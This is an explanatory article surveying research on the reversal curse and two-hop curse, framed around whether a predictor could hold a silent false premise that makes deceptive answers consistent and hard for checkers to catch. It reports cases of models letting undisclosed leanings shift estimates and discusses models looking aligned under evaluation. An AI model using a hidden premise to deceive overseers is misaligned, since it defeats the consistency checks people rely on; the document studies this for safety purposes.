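# Can a language model reason consistently from a premise it never states? The reversal curse, the two-hop curse and hidden false assumptions

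## What it would take to reason from a premise that is never stated

A predictor is a trained neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, that takes a question with its context and returns a probability or an answer. Ideally it returns the honest posterior, P(y|x), which is the probability of the answer y in the context x given only the prior (what was likely before any data came in) and the actual data. A network could instead return P(y|x,E), answering as if an invented claim E were true. E is a silent premise if it appears neither in the input nor in any text the network writes.

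If E influenced every answer it bears on, one assumption could replace thousands of separate lies. The answers would also agree with one another, so a checker who compared them would find no contradiction.

The safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) depends on coordinated errors being rare. The paper counts giving too much weight to a hidden explanation of the data as one of these errors. Whether real networks can sustain such an error is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from research on the simpler question of how well a network uses a fact it has stored.

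### The dam and the inspector

Let E be "the inspector certified the dam last week". Suppose the honest probability that the dam fails is 0.20, and the honest probability that the inspector was in town last week is 0.10. A certificate would lower the probability of failure to 0.02. The inspector must be in town to certify the dam, so given E, the probability that the inspector was in town is 1.

A network that reasoned from E throughout would return 0.02 for failure and 1 for the inspector. Many of its other answers would have to change to match, such as whether the inspectorate's register has a new entry, whether the inspector claimed travel costs, and what an insurer would now charge. A network in which E affects only the first answer would also return 0.02 for failure, but it would still return 0.10 for the inspector, and about 0.20 for failure when the question adds that E is false. These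 three numbers are inconsistent with one another, though each looks reasonable alone.

Two rules of probability show this. A claim cannot be likelier than something it implies, so E can have a probability of at most 0.10, and "not E" has at least 0.90. The probability of failure is then a weighted average over the two cases:

P(fails) = P(fails | E) × P(E) + P(fails | not E) × P(not E) ≥ 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

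The network's 0.02 probability of failure is nine times too low. If each probability is the price of a bet that pays $1, a bettor can profit from the gap whatever happens. The bettor buys the bet on failure for 2 cents and a fifth of the bet on the inspector's presence (E) for another 2 cents, then sells, for 20 cents, a bet on failure that is cancelled if E is true. If E is false, the two failure bets offset each other and the bettor keeps 16 cents. If E is true, the bettor refunds the 20 cents but collects 20 cents from the bet on E, and so gains at least 16 cents.

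A milder distortion has the same problem. If the probability of failure is 0.02 given E and 0.20 otherwise, a network that answers p for failure must, to be consistent, give E a probability of (0.20 − p)/0.18. An answer of 0.11 puts E at one half, so the network must also give a probability of at least one half that the inspector was in town. The same constraint applies to its answer to the direct question, "did the inspector certify the dam?" A fully consistent network would answer with something close to 1 and reveal the premise, so the premise stays hidden only because nobody knows which question to ask.

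Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used both of these rules, among ten, to test forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They too measured a contradiction by the profit it would guarantee a trader. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The team also built a forecaster that corrected a model's answers by trading related questions against each other. It became more consistent on the rules the team had optimised for, but not on the others. The models date from 2024, but they show that ordinary forecasters can contradict themselves without a hidden premise. An incoherent set of answers is therefore not evidence of a hidden premise, though it does show that no single premise governs the whole set.

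### What one pass through a network can do

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. The input arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then revises these lists. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part transforms the list at each position separately. The lists between layers are called hidden states, or activations. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the hidden states. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed.

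A single forward pass runs the input through all the layers, in order, to produce the next token. Within a pass, information can move from earlier words to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but never from a higher layer to a lower one. It can return to the lower layers only as text, when the model writes a token that becomes input to the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this fact. A task that needs a long enough sequence of dependent steps will not fit in one pass, so the model has to write some of the steps in its chain of thought, the intermediate text it produces before its answer.

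They also report that in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the longest chain of computation without a readable token is at most 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. An operation can be as small as adding two numbers, so thousands of operations do not amount to thousands of reasoning steps. The limit is fixed before the model receives a question.

The budget has grown slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that across open models a closely related measure mostly follows the number of layers. It also quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computational depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This slow growth could end with architectures that feed hidden states, instead of words, back into the network, which would let a model take many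 more steps without writing any of them down.

### Facts in the weights, facts in the input

A network can draw on a fact in its input, which attention can consult afresh for each question, or on a fact stored in its weights during training. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a song in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* If the prompt states that Stevie Wonder's mother is Lula and that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, a model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Without those two statements, it has to find both facts in its weights and combine them.

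Yang and colleagues treat a relation as a function. If e₁ is the song and r₁ is "singer of", then r₁(e₁) is Stevie Wonder; if r₂ is "mother of", the answer is r₂(r₁(e₁)). The middle term, e₂ = r₁(e₁), is called the bridge entity. It does not appear in the question, but the second lookup requires it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the notation to any number of steps, with one more bridge entity for each added step. A direct question asks for a stored fact itself, while a composed question is one that a model can answer only by combining that fact with at least one other.

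The order of the lookups matters because the layers run in sequence. In the simplest picture, the network has to identify Stevie Wonder in an early enough layer that later layers can look up his mother. The architecture allows this. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer on conclusions that models reach without visible steps, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model told to answer at once can reply "Camilo José Cela" without writing "1989". Evans presumes that the model combines the two facts inside the forward pass, since its training text is unlikely to have paired Swift with Cela.

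To draw most consequences from an unstated premise, a model must combine it with other things it has learned. If the premise is "the inspector certified the dam", the model must combine it with what it has stored about certified dams to infer a low probability of failure, and with how inspections work to infer the inspector's whereabouts. Two known failures are therefore relevant. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. In the two-hop curse, a model that has learned A→B and B→C separately cannot go from A to C without written reasoning.

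### Inference paid for in advance

Most predictors rely on amortized inference, in which a network learns to give the result of inference directly instead of starting from the evidence and working through the implications for each question. *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) describes this as doing a large amount of computation once, after which each query takes a single function application. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, have since trained one network that takes a description of a statistical model along with the observations and returns an approximate posterior, using far less computation per query than standard sampling methods.

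*Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out that an amortized approximation holds only over the range of cases that the training simulator produced. The same caution applies to a predictor with an unstated premise. Unless training happened to build a step in the forward pass that starts from E and derives what follows, it must have shaped each E-consistent answer in some other way.

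The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose can't use memory of earlier questions to stay consistent either. They define it as stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current query. Whatever makes its answer about the inspector agree with its answer about the dam must come from the weights each time.

### Four ways to hold the premise

The most efficient arrangement is to store E once in the weights, as a fact that other computations can retrieve when needed. This would make deception easy, because one small change would alter every dependent answer. But it works only if the layers that need the fact can access it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) describes the typical failure. A model finetuned (trained further) to treat a woman as a citizen of Japan names Japan when asked for her country. When asked for the head of state of her country, it names the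 head of state of her old country or someone who is not a head of state.

E could also be an internal state that the network recomputes for each question, whatever its topic. Finetuning does produce such states. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, finetuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks such as always choosing the riskier option. In many cases, the training in effect added one constant vector to the hidden states. The vector pointed in nearly the same direction even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar, and it was enough to make the model describe itself as a risk-taker. They propose that the model already had a general concept of risk, used in many of its other computations, and that the vector pushes the hidden states towards that concept.

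Pushing a model towards a concept does less than giving it a premise. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, recorded how a sentence such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changed the hidden states of two Qwen3.5 models, then added that fixed change back in a later conversation that didn't contain the sentence. The models used the fact properly in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the sentence was in the input. The study's closest test of a premise was a balanced set of yes/no questions ("Is my dog called Pepper?", "Is my dog called Max?"). Accuracy was 0.94 with the fact in the input, but never rose above chance (0.50) with the stored change. In the larger model, the change made "yes" more likely whether or not it was correct. In the dam example, a push of this kind might make every structure look safer while leaving the inspector at 0.10.

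General leanings do spread across answers, however, and models often fail to disclose them. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein et al., 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will pop when the user is thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user is thinking of investing in OpenAI. The model mostly does not mention this influence. Many such biases are small, and a preference has less exact implications than a factual claim. Still, these leanings are the clearest case of a single hidden cause affecting many answers.

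The network might have no E at all, only many separately stored answers that happen to fit it: 0.02 for the dam in one place, 1 for the inspector in another. Its answers would look like the result of reasoning from E until someone asked a question that training did not cover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a lookup table with the correct output for every possible input can reproduce any function, but its size grows exponentially with the size of the input. Training such a network would also lose the advantage of a single unstated premise, because each false answer would have to be installed separately. Real models store some true facts this way. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports widespread shortcut-like memorization in modern language models. Yang and colleagues point out that if a model recalls a complex fact directly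 instead of inferring it from simpler ones, editing the simpler facts will never change its answer.

Finally, the network can write E down in its reasoning and work from there. This removes the limit on depth, because each written step starts a new pass from the bottom layer, but E is then no longer a silent premise. In the other three arrangements, E does not appear in the text, although researchers can recover some intermediate entities from hidden states, as Liu and colleagues did with two open models.

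Written reasoning shows only what the model puts into it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the answer fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 54 million, says repeatedly that its estimate is honest, and ends at 36 million. A careful reader can see the estimate fall, but the text doesn't include the reason.

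Experiments on reversed facts, two-step questions and knowledge edits (changes to the weights meant to replace one stored fact with another) test the route through the weights. Synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on many generated documents that take a false claim for granted, tests the weights and the standing internal state together, because researchers cannot tell from the answers alone which one carries the claim. When a model answers a composed question correctly, it may have stored that answer separately instead of combining the facts. Experimenters try to rule this out by pairing facts that are unlikely to have appeared together in training. Written reasoning mostly serves as a comparison, in which the same model gets the same question with room to write out its steps.

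## The reversal curse: facts learned in one direction only

The simplest inferences from a fact require no other fact. If Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then the first woman in space was Valentina Tereshkova. Anyone who learns the first statement can immediately infer the second, but language models that learn it often can't.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They invented celebrities so that the facts could not have been in any model's earlier training data, then finetuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. A further group of facts appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

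When the question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time and the right description for a name 50.0% of the time. Descriptions are harder to match word for word. When the question reversed that order, the model gave the right name 0.0% of the time and the right description 0.1% of the time.

A model could score zero and still have partly learned the reversed fact, if the correct name had become more likely without becoming the most likely answer. The team therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, using four sizes of GPT-3 with three training runs each. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one. Larger models, a larger dataset,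 a different model family and a question-and-answer format made no difference either.

The second experiment used real people and no finetuning. GPT-4 correctly named a parent of a popular celebrity 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training text presented these facts, and OpenAI may have trained the model not to reveal information about private individuals. Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap.

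The curse applies only to facts stored in the model's weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt and asked for its reverse, every GPT-3 model scored 100% except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of the two directions.

### Why training strengthens only one direction

A model reads "A is B" from left to right during training, so its weights are adjusted to make B more likely after A. It never has to predict A from B, because A came first. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this training may add information about B to the network's representation of A. Adding information about A to the representation of B would also make sense, but the update is "myopic", meaning that it depends only on the prediction the model has just made.

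A consistent reasoner couldn't learn this way, because Bayes' rule ties the two directions together:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

If P(B | A) rises from near zero to near one while P(A) and P(B | not A) stay the same, then P(A | B) must also rise. Next-token training does not enforce this.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the asymmetry arises in a simplified transformer with one layer. Each entity is a single token, and the model's associations form a table, Y. The entry in row A and column B is the score that B receives as the next token when A is in the input. The probability of B is then

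P(B | A →) = exp(Y[A,B]) / Σₓ exp(Y[A,x])

where the sum runs over all M tokens in the vocabulary. A training step on "A → B" raises the entry for B in row A and lowers the other entries in that row. It leaves row B alone, because B was the output and not part of the input. A reverse question, "B ←", reads row B. As training continues, the probability of the trained answer therefore approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, which is a random guess.

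The same table yields a second result, which Zhu and colleagues call intransitivity. Suppose the model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate examples. The first raises an entry in row A and the second raises an entry in row B. When asked directly what A leads to, the model reads row A, where training never raised the entry for C. The probabilities of B given A and of C given B approach 1, but the probability of C given A stays at or below 1/M. This result is the theoretical counterpart of the two-hop curse. It applies when the two steps are trained separately, but a model may learn to go from A to C directly if both steps appear in one training sequence.

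These proofs cover a very small network that starts with an empty table. To test the first result on a larger model, the team trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. It learned its training sentences almost perfectly, but it did no better than a uniform guess on the missing direction of the 60 pairs.

Evidence also comes from ordinary pretraining. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affect a model's outputs. When a model predicted B from A, examples in which A came before B had far more influence than examples in the opposite order. Similarly, text in which English came before Mandarin helped translation into Mandarin much more than text in which Mandarin came first.

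### What the remedies teach the network

The most direct remedy is to also train on reversed text, as Golovneva and colleagues did in 2024. This can work, but it supplies the missing direction instead of getting the model to infer it. Wang and Sun object in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) that such methods sidestep the problem, since the model still does not store the two directions as one piece of knowledge.

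Changing the training objective looks more promising. A masked language model learns by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, so with a sentence "A is B" it sometimes has to predict A from B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with a version for ordinary next-token models, which read a sentence with blanks and then write it out in full. On the fictitious celebrities, the masked model answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly and the adapted next-token model 45.0%. Plain next-token training scored close to zero.

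They then repeated the training but never blanked out A. Reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test. The models had learned to answer the reverse question only because training had made them predict A from B.

They also looked for signs that the successful models stored each fact as a single, two-way record. If so, the internal state for "A is B" should be closer to the state for its reverse than to the states for unrelated facts. For both methods, the two were far apart. The models might instead have learned a general operation for reversing facts, which would make the difference between a fact's state and its reverse's state similar across facts. In the adapted next-token model, a linear classifier could not distinguish these differences from those between unrelated facts. A nonlinear link could still exist, but the results fit two separate records better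 than one.

A network may answer correctly in both directions without having a single fact behind the two answers. In that case, changing what it stores for one direction would leave the other unchanged, so a hidden premise would need at least two changes to cover both a fact and its reverse.

Diffusion language models take the fill-in-the-blank approach furthest. They generate text by filling in masked positions in any order, instead of writing from left to right. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) finetuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and several next-token models on facts in one direction. The table shows some of the results as percentages of exact answers. T-REx is a dataset of general facts about entities.

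| Model | Type | Parent to child: trained direction | Parent to child: reverse | T-REx: trained direction | T-REx: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 76.7 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 81.5 |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 62.0 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | next-token | 89.9 | 0.5 | 89.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | next-token | 99.0 | 3.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Masking alone does not fully explain these scores. It trains the model to recover A when B comes after the blank, but a reverse question puts B before it. Jeon and colleagues argue that B's position affects only how much the blank attends to B, not the stored link from B to A, so a link learned in one order remains partly usable in the other.

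They tested this in one-layer models by changing only how the network represents position. When position was part of each token's vector, reverse accuracy was 11.5% on sequences of ten tokens. With the method most current models use, which affects only attention, it was 43.1%. With a method that only adds a penalty or bonus for distance, it was 99.8%. A comparable one-layer next-token model scored zero.

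Other papers disagree about how fully diffusion models avoid the reversal curse. *DiffER* (2026) concludes that they remain susceptible, and attributes this to names being split into fragments, training data that favours one direction, and too few examples of inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a diffusion model that showed no reversal curse at any data scale tested, with reverse accuracy about 4% above forward accuracy. The results for LLaDA and Dream fall in between. The theory of Jeon and colleagues explains how evidence stored under one word order can be used for another, but it does not show that a model has inferred what "parent of" implies about "child of".

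Next-token models can also improve on reverse questions without seeing any reversed facts. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues added sentences that carry no information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", to the training data. A one-billion-parameter Llama model then answered about half of the reverse questions, up from almost none.

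Their explanation again uses a table of associations in a one-layer transformer, this time with four blocks that link A entities to A, A to B, B to A, and B to B. The forward facts fill the A-to-B block, and the empty identity statements fill the A-to-A and B-to-B blocks. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the simplest table that fits the data. If the network already represents the two relations as opposites, as it might with "husband" and "wife", the B-to-A block is also filled in the simplest table.

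This result shows that the theorem of Zhu and colleagues describes what a particular kind of training does, not a limit on what transformers can represent. But the remedy depends on the wording and on the length of the names. "The name of Alice is Alice" is as uninformative as the sentence about Alice's husband, yet with that wording the model never learned to reverse anything. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were one-token numbers and 10% when they were three tokens long. The model also learned the shortcut of answering that the wife of Bob is Bob.

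Wang and Sun offer another explanation, which fits the sensitivity to long names. They attribute the failure to poor binding, meaning that the network does not connect an entity it reads about with the same entity as an answer. When they gave each entity and relation a single learned vector, instead of a name that the model had to read and write, ordinary transformers learned reversal well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (1 means the right answer always came first). When each entity had a two-token name, accuracy was 0.0%, whatever the depth of the network. A redesigned model that predicted internal representations instead of words learned to reverse facts, though its designers had to specify where those representations were.

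Wang and Sun also show why reversal matters for longer inferences. Suppose a model stores "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z". Adding the numbers gives "8 equals Z", which the model has to reverse to "Z equals 8" before it can use Z in the next step. Their redesigned model solved such problems when the unknown was three steps from the known values, among hundreds or thousands of stored facts. It did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in their prompts. Standard transformers that had to rely on stored facts failed. A model working out the distant consequences of a premise would face the same obstacle at each such step.

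### Whether current models still show it

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage that led up to it. They then asked about encoded facts in both directions, where forward means the order in which the article mentions the two entities. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of forward questions and 74% of reverse questions correctly. Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse.

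A gap of nine points is much smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-4, but the two tests are too different to compare directly. The order in which a Wikipedia article states a fact is also only a rough guide to the order a model saw in training, since other texts may state it the other way round. Berglund and colleagues expected large and varied training sets to mask the curse in this way.

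Experiments that control the training order still find the reversal curse. Qwen-3.5 in the table above is a recent model built for reasoning, and it scored between 0 and 3% on reverse questions. It has only four billion parameters, so a much larger current model might do better. But in the only test across a wide range of sizes, Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement between GPT-3 models with 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The most likely explanation is that frontier models answer most reverse questions because their training text stated the facts in both directions. An invented premise would lack that advantage unless training also stated it in both directions.

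### From the evidence back to the premise

Suppose the inspectorate in the dam example is responsible for 50 dams and certified exactly one of them last week. With no other information, the probability that it was this dam is 0.02. Now suppose training has stored the premise only in the direction from the dam to its certificate. When asked what happened at the dam last week, the network answers as though the inspector had certified it, but when asked which dam the inspectorate certified, it still gives this one a probability of 0.02. The two answers conflict, because if this dam has the only certificate, the second probability must be 1.

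Explanations run in the same direction as the second question, from an effect back to its cause. A new entry in the register, a travel claim or a lower insurance premium could be an effect of the certificate. A network that applied the premise consistently would treat the certificate as certain whichever effect the question started from. If the network learned the premise in one direction only, its answer to "what does the certificate imply?" may change while its answer to "what explains the lower premium?" stays the same.

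This step goes beyond the experiments, which reverse only names, descriptions, family relations and simple comparisons. Berglund and colleagues list logical implications among the relations still to be tested. Explanations may also be easier to reverse than names, because ordinary text often discusses the causes of common events. A model will have read many times that safer structures cost less to insure, but it would not have read the link the premise needs, that this particular premium fell because of an invented certificate.

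The curse may only be about recalling names. Calderon and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. When they offered the answers as multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. They conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it. Berglund and colleagues similarly concede that a language model could have inferred "B is A" without producing it when asked, because it predicts what people would write.

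In a multiple-choice question, the correct name is among the options, so the network can look up what it has stored about each name and pick the one that matches the description. This requires only the forward link, from name to description. In the original likelihood test, the network had to assign a probability to the name after reading only the description, and the correct name was no more likely than other names. The multiple-choice result is therefore compatible with facts being stored in one direction only. The curse is not confined to names. In a third experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models on instructions about how to answer certain questions. When the instruction gave the question before the answer, the models followed it more than 80% of the time. When it gave the answer first, they followed it less than 7% of the time, which was probably chance.

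Whether a premise affects a predictor's answer largely depends on whether the question mentions it. "Given the new entry in the register, how likely is it that the inspector certified the dam?" states the premise in the input, where a forward link may be enough to affect the answer. "What best explains the new entry?" requires the network to produce the premise itself, which is the direction that training has not strengthened. This limit helps anyone looking for hidden premises by stopping a premise from reaching all the answers it should, which creates contradictions to find. But it also keeps the premise out of the answers to open questions, where a checker who did not suspect it might otherwise come across it.

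When Calderon and colleagues let GPT-5 reason in writing before answering, the gap between forward and reverse questions fell from nine points to two. They believe the extra text mainly helps the model find facts it has already stored. Writing also lets a model propose an answer and check it in the forward direction, as it can with the options in a multiple-choice question, though a premise recovered this way would no longer be unstated.

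## The two-hop curse: separately learned facts that do not combine

To infer most consequences of a premise, a model must combine it with a second fact, whereas reversing a fact requires only the fact itself. Zhu and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer cannot combine two facts if it learned them from separate examples. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether full-sized language models have the same problem, and named it.

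### Invented couples and their birth cities

They invented 693 triplets, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay's birth city is Showing. The team used common English words as names because each is a single token. No model could have read about these couples before, so it could not have memorised a link between Russ and Showing. A model that names the birth city of Russ's spouse without first writing "Hay" must have combined the two facts within the forward pass.

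For 450 of the triplets, the finetuning data contained both the single facts and the two-step question, answered once with written reasoning and once without it. These examples showed the models how to answer two-step questions. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, and the team kept the two-step questions for the test. Every question and answer came in 30 paraphrases, which made 68,580 pairs. The two facts about a test triplet never appeared in the same document.

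The team finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could answer the new two-step questions when they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4o did so less well than GPT-4o-mini, which the team suspects was due to OpenAI's finetuning service. When the models had to answer immediately, all four performed at chance.

As with the reversal curse, accuracy alone could hide partial learning, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss, which is higher when a model gives the correct answer a lower probability. The two open models showed no sign of partial learning. Throughout training, their loss for the correct city was about the same as their loss for a random city from the test set.

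The success with written reasoning shows that the models had stored both facts, could retrieve them, and understood the question. The only difference was whether "Hay" appeared as text before the answer. When the team removed the 450 worked examples from Llama's training data, its immediate answers stayed at chance, but its answers with written reasoning became much worse. Balesni and colleagues suspect that a network learns "Hay" in a form suited to output, which later layers cannot use to look up the second fact. Their two attempts to fix this inside the network failed.

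### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The result changed when a second experiment put both facts about a couple in the same training document, always with the marriage first. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the unseen two-step questions correctly without written reasoning.

However, this may not be reasoning. When a document mentions Russ and later Showing, training directly makes Showing more likely after Russ, so the model can produce Showing without using Hay. The researchers offer this explanation themselves. They also separated the two facts with other text. Sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the loss was better than for random answers, but a model could achieve that by making any city in the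 right document more likely. Comparing the correct city with the other cities in that document would have been a stricter test.

In another test, Llama received the facts in the prompt, without any finetuning. The prompt covered eleven couples in random order, and the question concerned one of them. The model again did better than chance without written reasoning. With both facts in the prompt, it doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. Attention can connect the sentence about Russ to the sentence about Hay because the name "Hay" appears in both.

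The reversal curse also did not occur for facts in the prompt. In both cases, a model can use a sentence in its prompt to make inferences that it cannot make after training on the same sentence. A silent premise never has this advantage because it never appears in the prompt. If someone typed "the inspector certified the dam last week" into the prompt, the model might apply it widely, but anyone reading the prompt would see it.

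A question can still supply one of the two facts. If it mentions that certified dams rarely fail, the network only has to recall from its weights that the dam is certified. Balesni and colleagues did not test this mixed case. It could matter for a predictor that receives long contexts, because a detailed question would contain more of the background needed to reason from a premise.

### An invented fact joined to a real one

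The first experiment is a poor model of a hidden premise because both of its facts are invented. A network that assumes a false certificate still has its ordinary knowledge of dams, inspectors and insurance, and nearly all consequences of the premise depend on that knowledge. The network would have to combine two invented facts only if the deception were more elaborate, for example if it had also invented the inspector and the inspector's home town.

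The team's last finetuning experiment comes much closer. It taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that each linked an invented person to something real, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The model already knew from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. The experiment tested whether it could name the creator of Nadia's favourite language without first writing "Scala".

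The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 such facts, on subjects like programming languages and countries of birth. The model correctly answered more than 99% of direct questions about the new facts and about 65% of questions that asked about the real things by name. When it had to combine the two without written reasoning, it was right about 20% of the time, clearly above chance. Balesni and colleagues take this as proof that language models can combine separately learned facts in a single forward pass, since no text could have linked Nadia to Odersky.

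A premise's propagation rate is the share of composed questions that a model answers as the premise implies after learning it. A rate of 20% should be compared with the 65%, because the model could hardly name the creator of Nadia's favourite language if it did not know who created Scala. On that basis, the model drew a little under a third of the conclusions it could have drawn from the new facts.

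Shi repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,380 two-step questions and found somewhat lower rates. After plain finetuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% of them correctly, compared with 67% when the question named the real thing. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 11% correctly, compared with 66%. A different method of writing the facts into the weights raised the two-step rates to 49% for Llama and 41% for Qwen.

For the dam, the half-real result suggests that the premise would affect only a minority of the related answers. In the original experiment, accuracy varied widely with the kind of thing that linked the two facts and the kind of answer required. The affected answers might therefore cluster by topic. For example, the premise might change most answers about insurance but none about travel, and someone who asked only about insurance would find the answers mostly consistent.

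This comparison has limits. The answers in the experiment were names, dates and places, while the answers to the dam questions are probabilities. The models had about eight billion parameters. Nobody can explain why one real fact makes such a difference. It surprised Balesni and colleagues, who report that the learning rate, the length of training and the use of paraphrases do not account for it.

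### A new title

The paper was originally subtitled "LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C" and is now titled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The half-real experiment had shown that the old subtitle was false as a general statement, because a model can combine two facts it learned separately.

The change also weakens the conclusion about safety. An early version suggested that the two-hop curse, like the reversal curse, might be a fundamental limit, and that an AI system would find it harder to pursue hidden goals if models reason badly without writing out their steps. The revised version warns that experimental conditions can produce both failures and successes. A model that fails on invented facts may have abilities that the test missed, while one that succeeds on real facts may have memorised the answer or seen the two facts together.

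The revised paper also questions whether trivia about spouses and cities represents the reasoning that matters most for safety. A model reasoning about how to look aligned during an evaluation, for example, may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and others may be more prominent in its weights than a fact it learned from 30 paraphrases. A false premise that training reinforced in many contexts might also be prominent, in which case the experiments with a few hundred invented couples would underestimate its effect on the model's reasoning.

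### People who appear only in single facts

A model may store facts added by finetuning differently from those it learned in pretraining. Researchers also can't check which facts appeared together in an ordinary model's pretraining text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by pretraining small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people.

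Each biography gave six attributes, such as birthday and employer, along with one friend and one enemy. The team divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. The pretraining text contained single facts about both groups. It also included composed facts, such as the birth city of someone's friend, for the exposed group but not the held-out group.

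When the training text never combined the facts, the models correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts and about 1% of two-step questions. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly. Finetuning a small set of added weights on two-step questions about the exposed people raised accuracy on that group to 8%, but did not raise it on the held-out group. Finetuning all the weights raised accuracy on the exposed group to 99%, but the model lost nearly everything it had learned about the held-out people, including their single facts.

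Karmim and colleagues then tried nine ways of adding extra text about the exposed group to the pretraining data. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from the smallest model after finetuning on three quarters of the exposed people. The exposed column covers the remaining quarter.

| Composed text about exposed people | Exposed: two-step | Held-out: two-step | Held-out: single facts |
|---|---|---|---|
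| None | 1 | 1 | 97 |
| Sentences that leave out the friend's name | 54 | 1 | 75 |
| Sentences that include the friend's name | 2 | 2 | 89 |
| Structured records that leave out the name | 71 | 1 | 40 |
| Structured records that include the name | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| All four kinds | 76 | 1 | 82 |

No format helped the held-out group. Forgetting could explain part of this, since composed text took up 70% of each training batch, leaving less room for single facts. But even when the model had retained both single facts about a held-out person, it never combined them. A second type of model, built like Llama 3, showed the same pattern.

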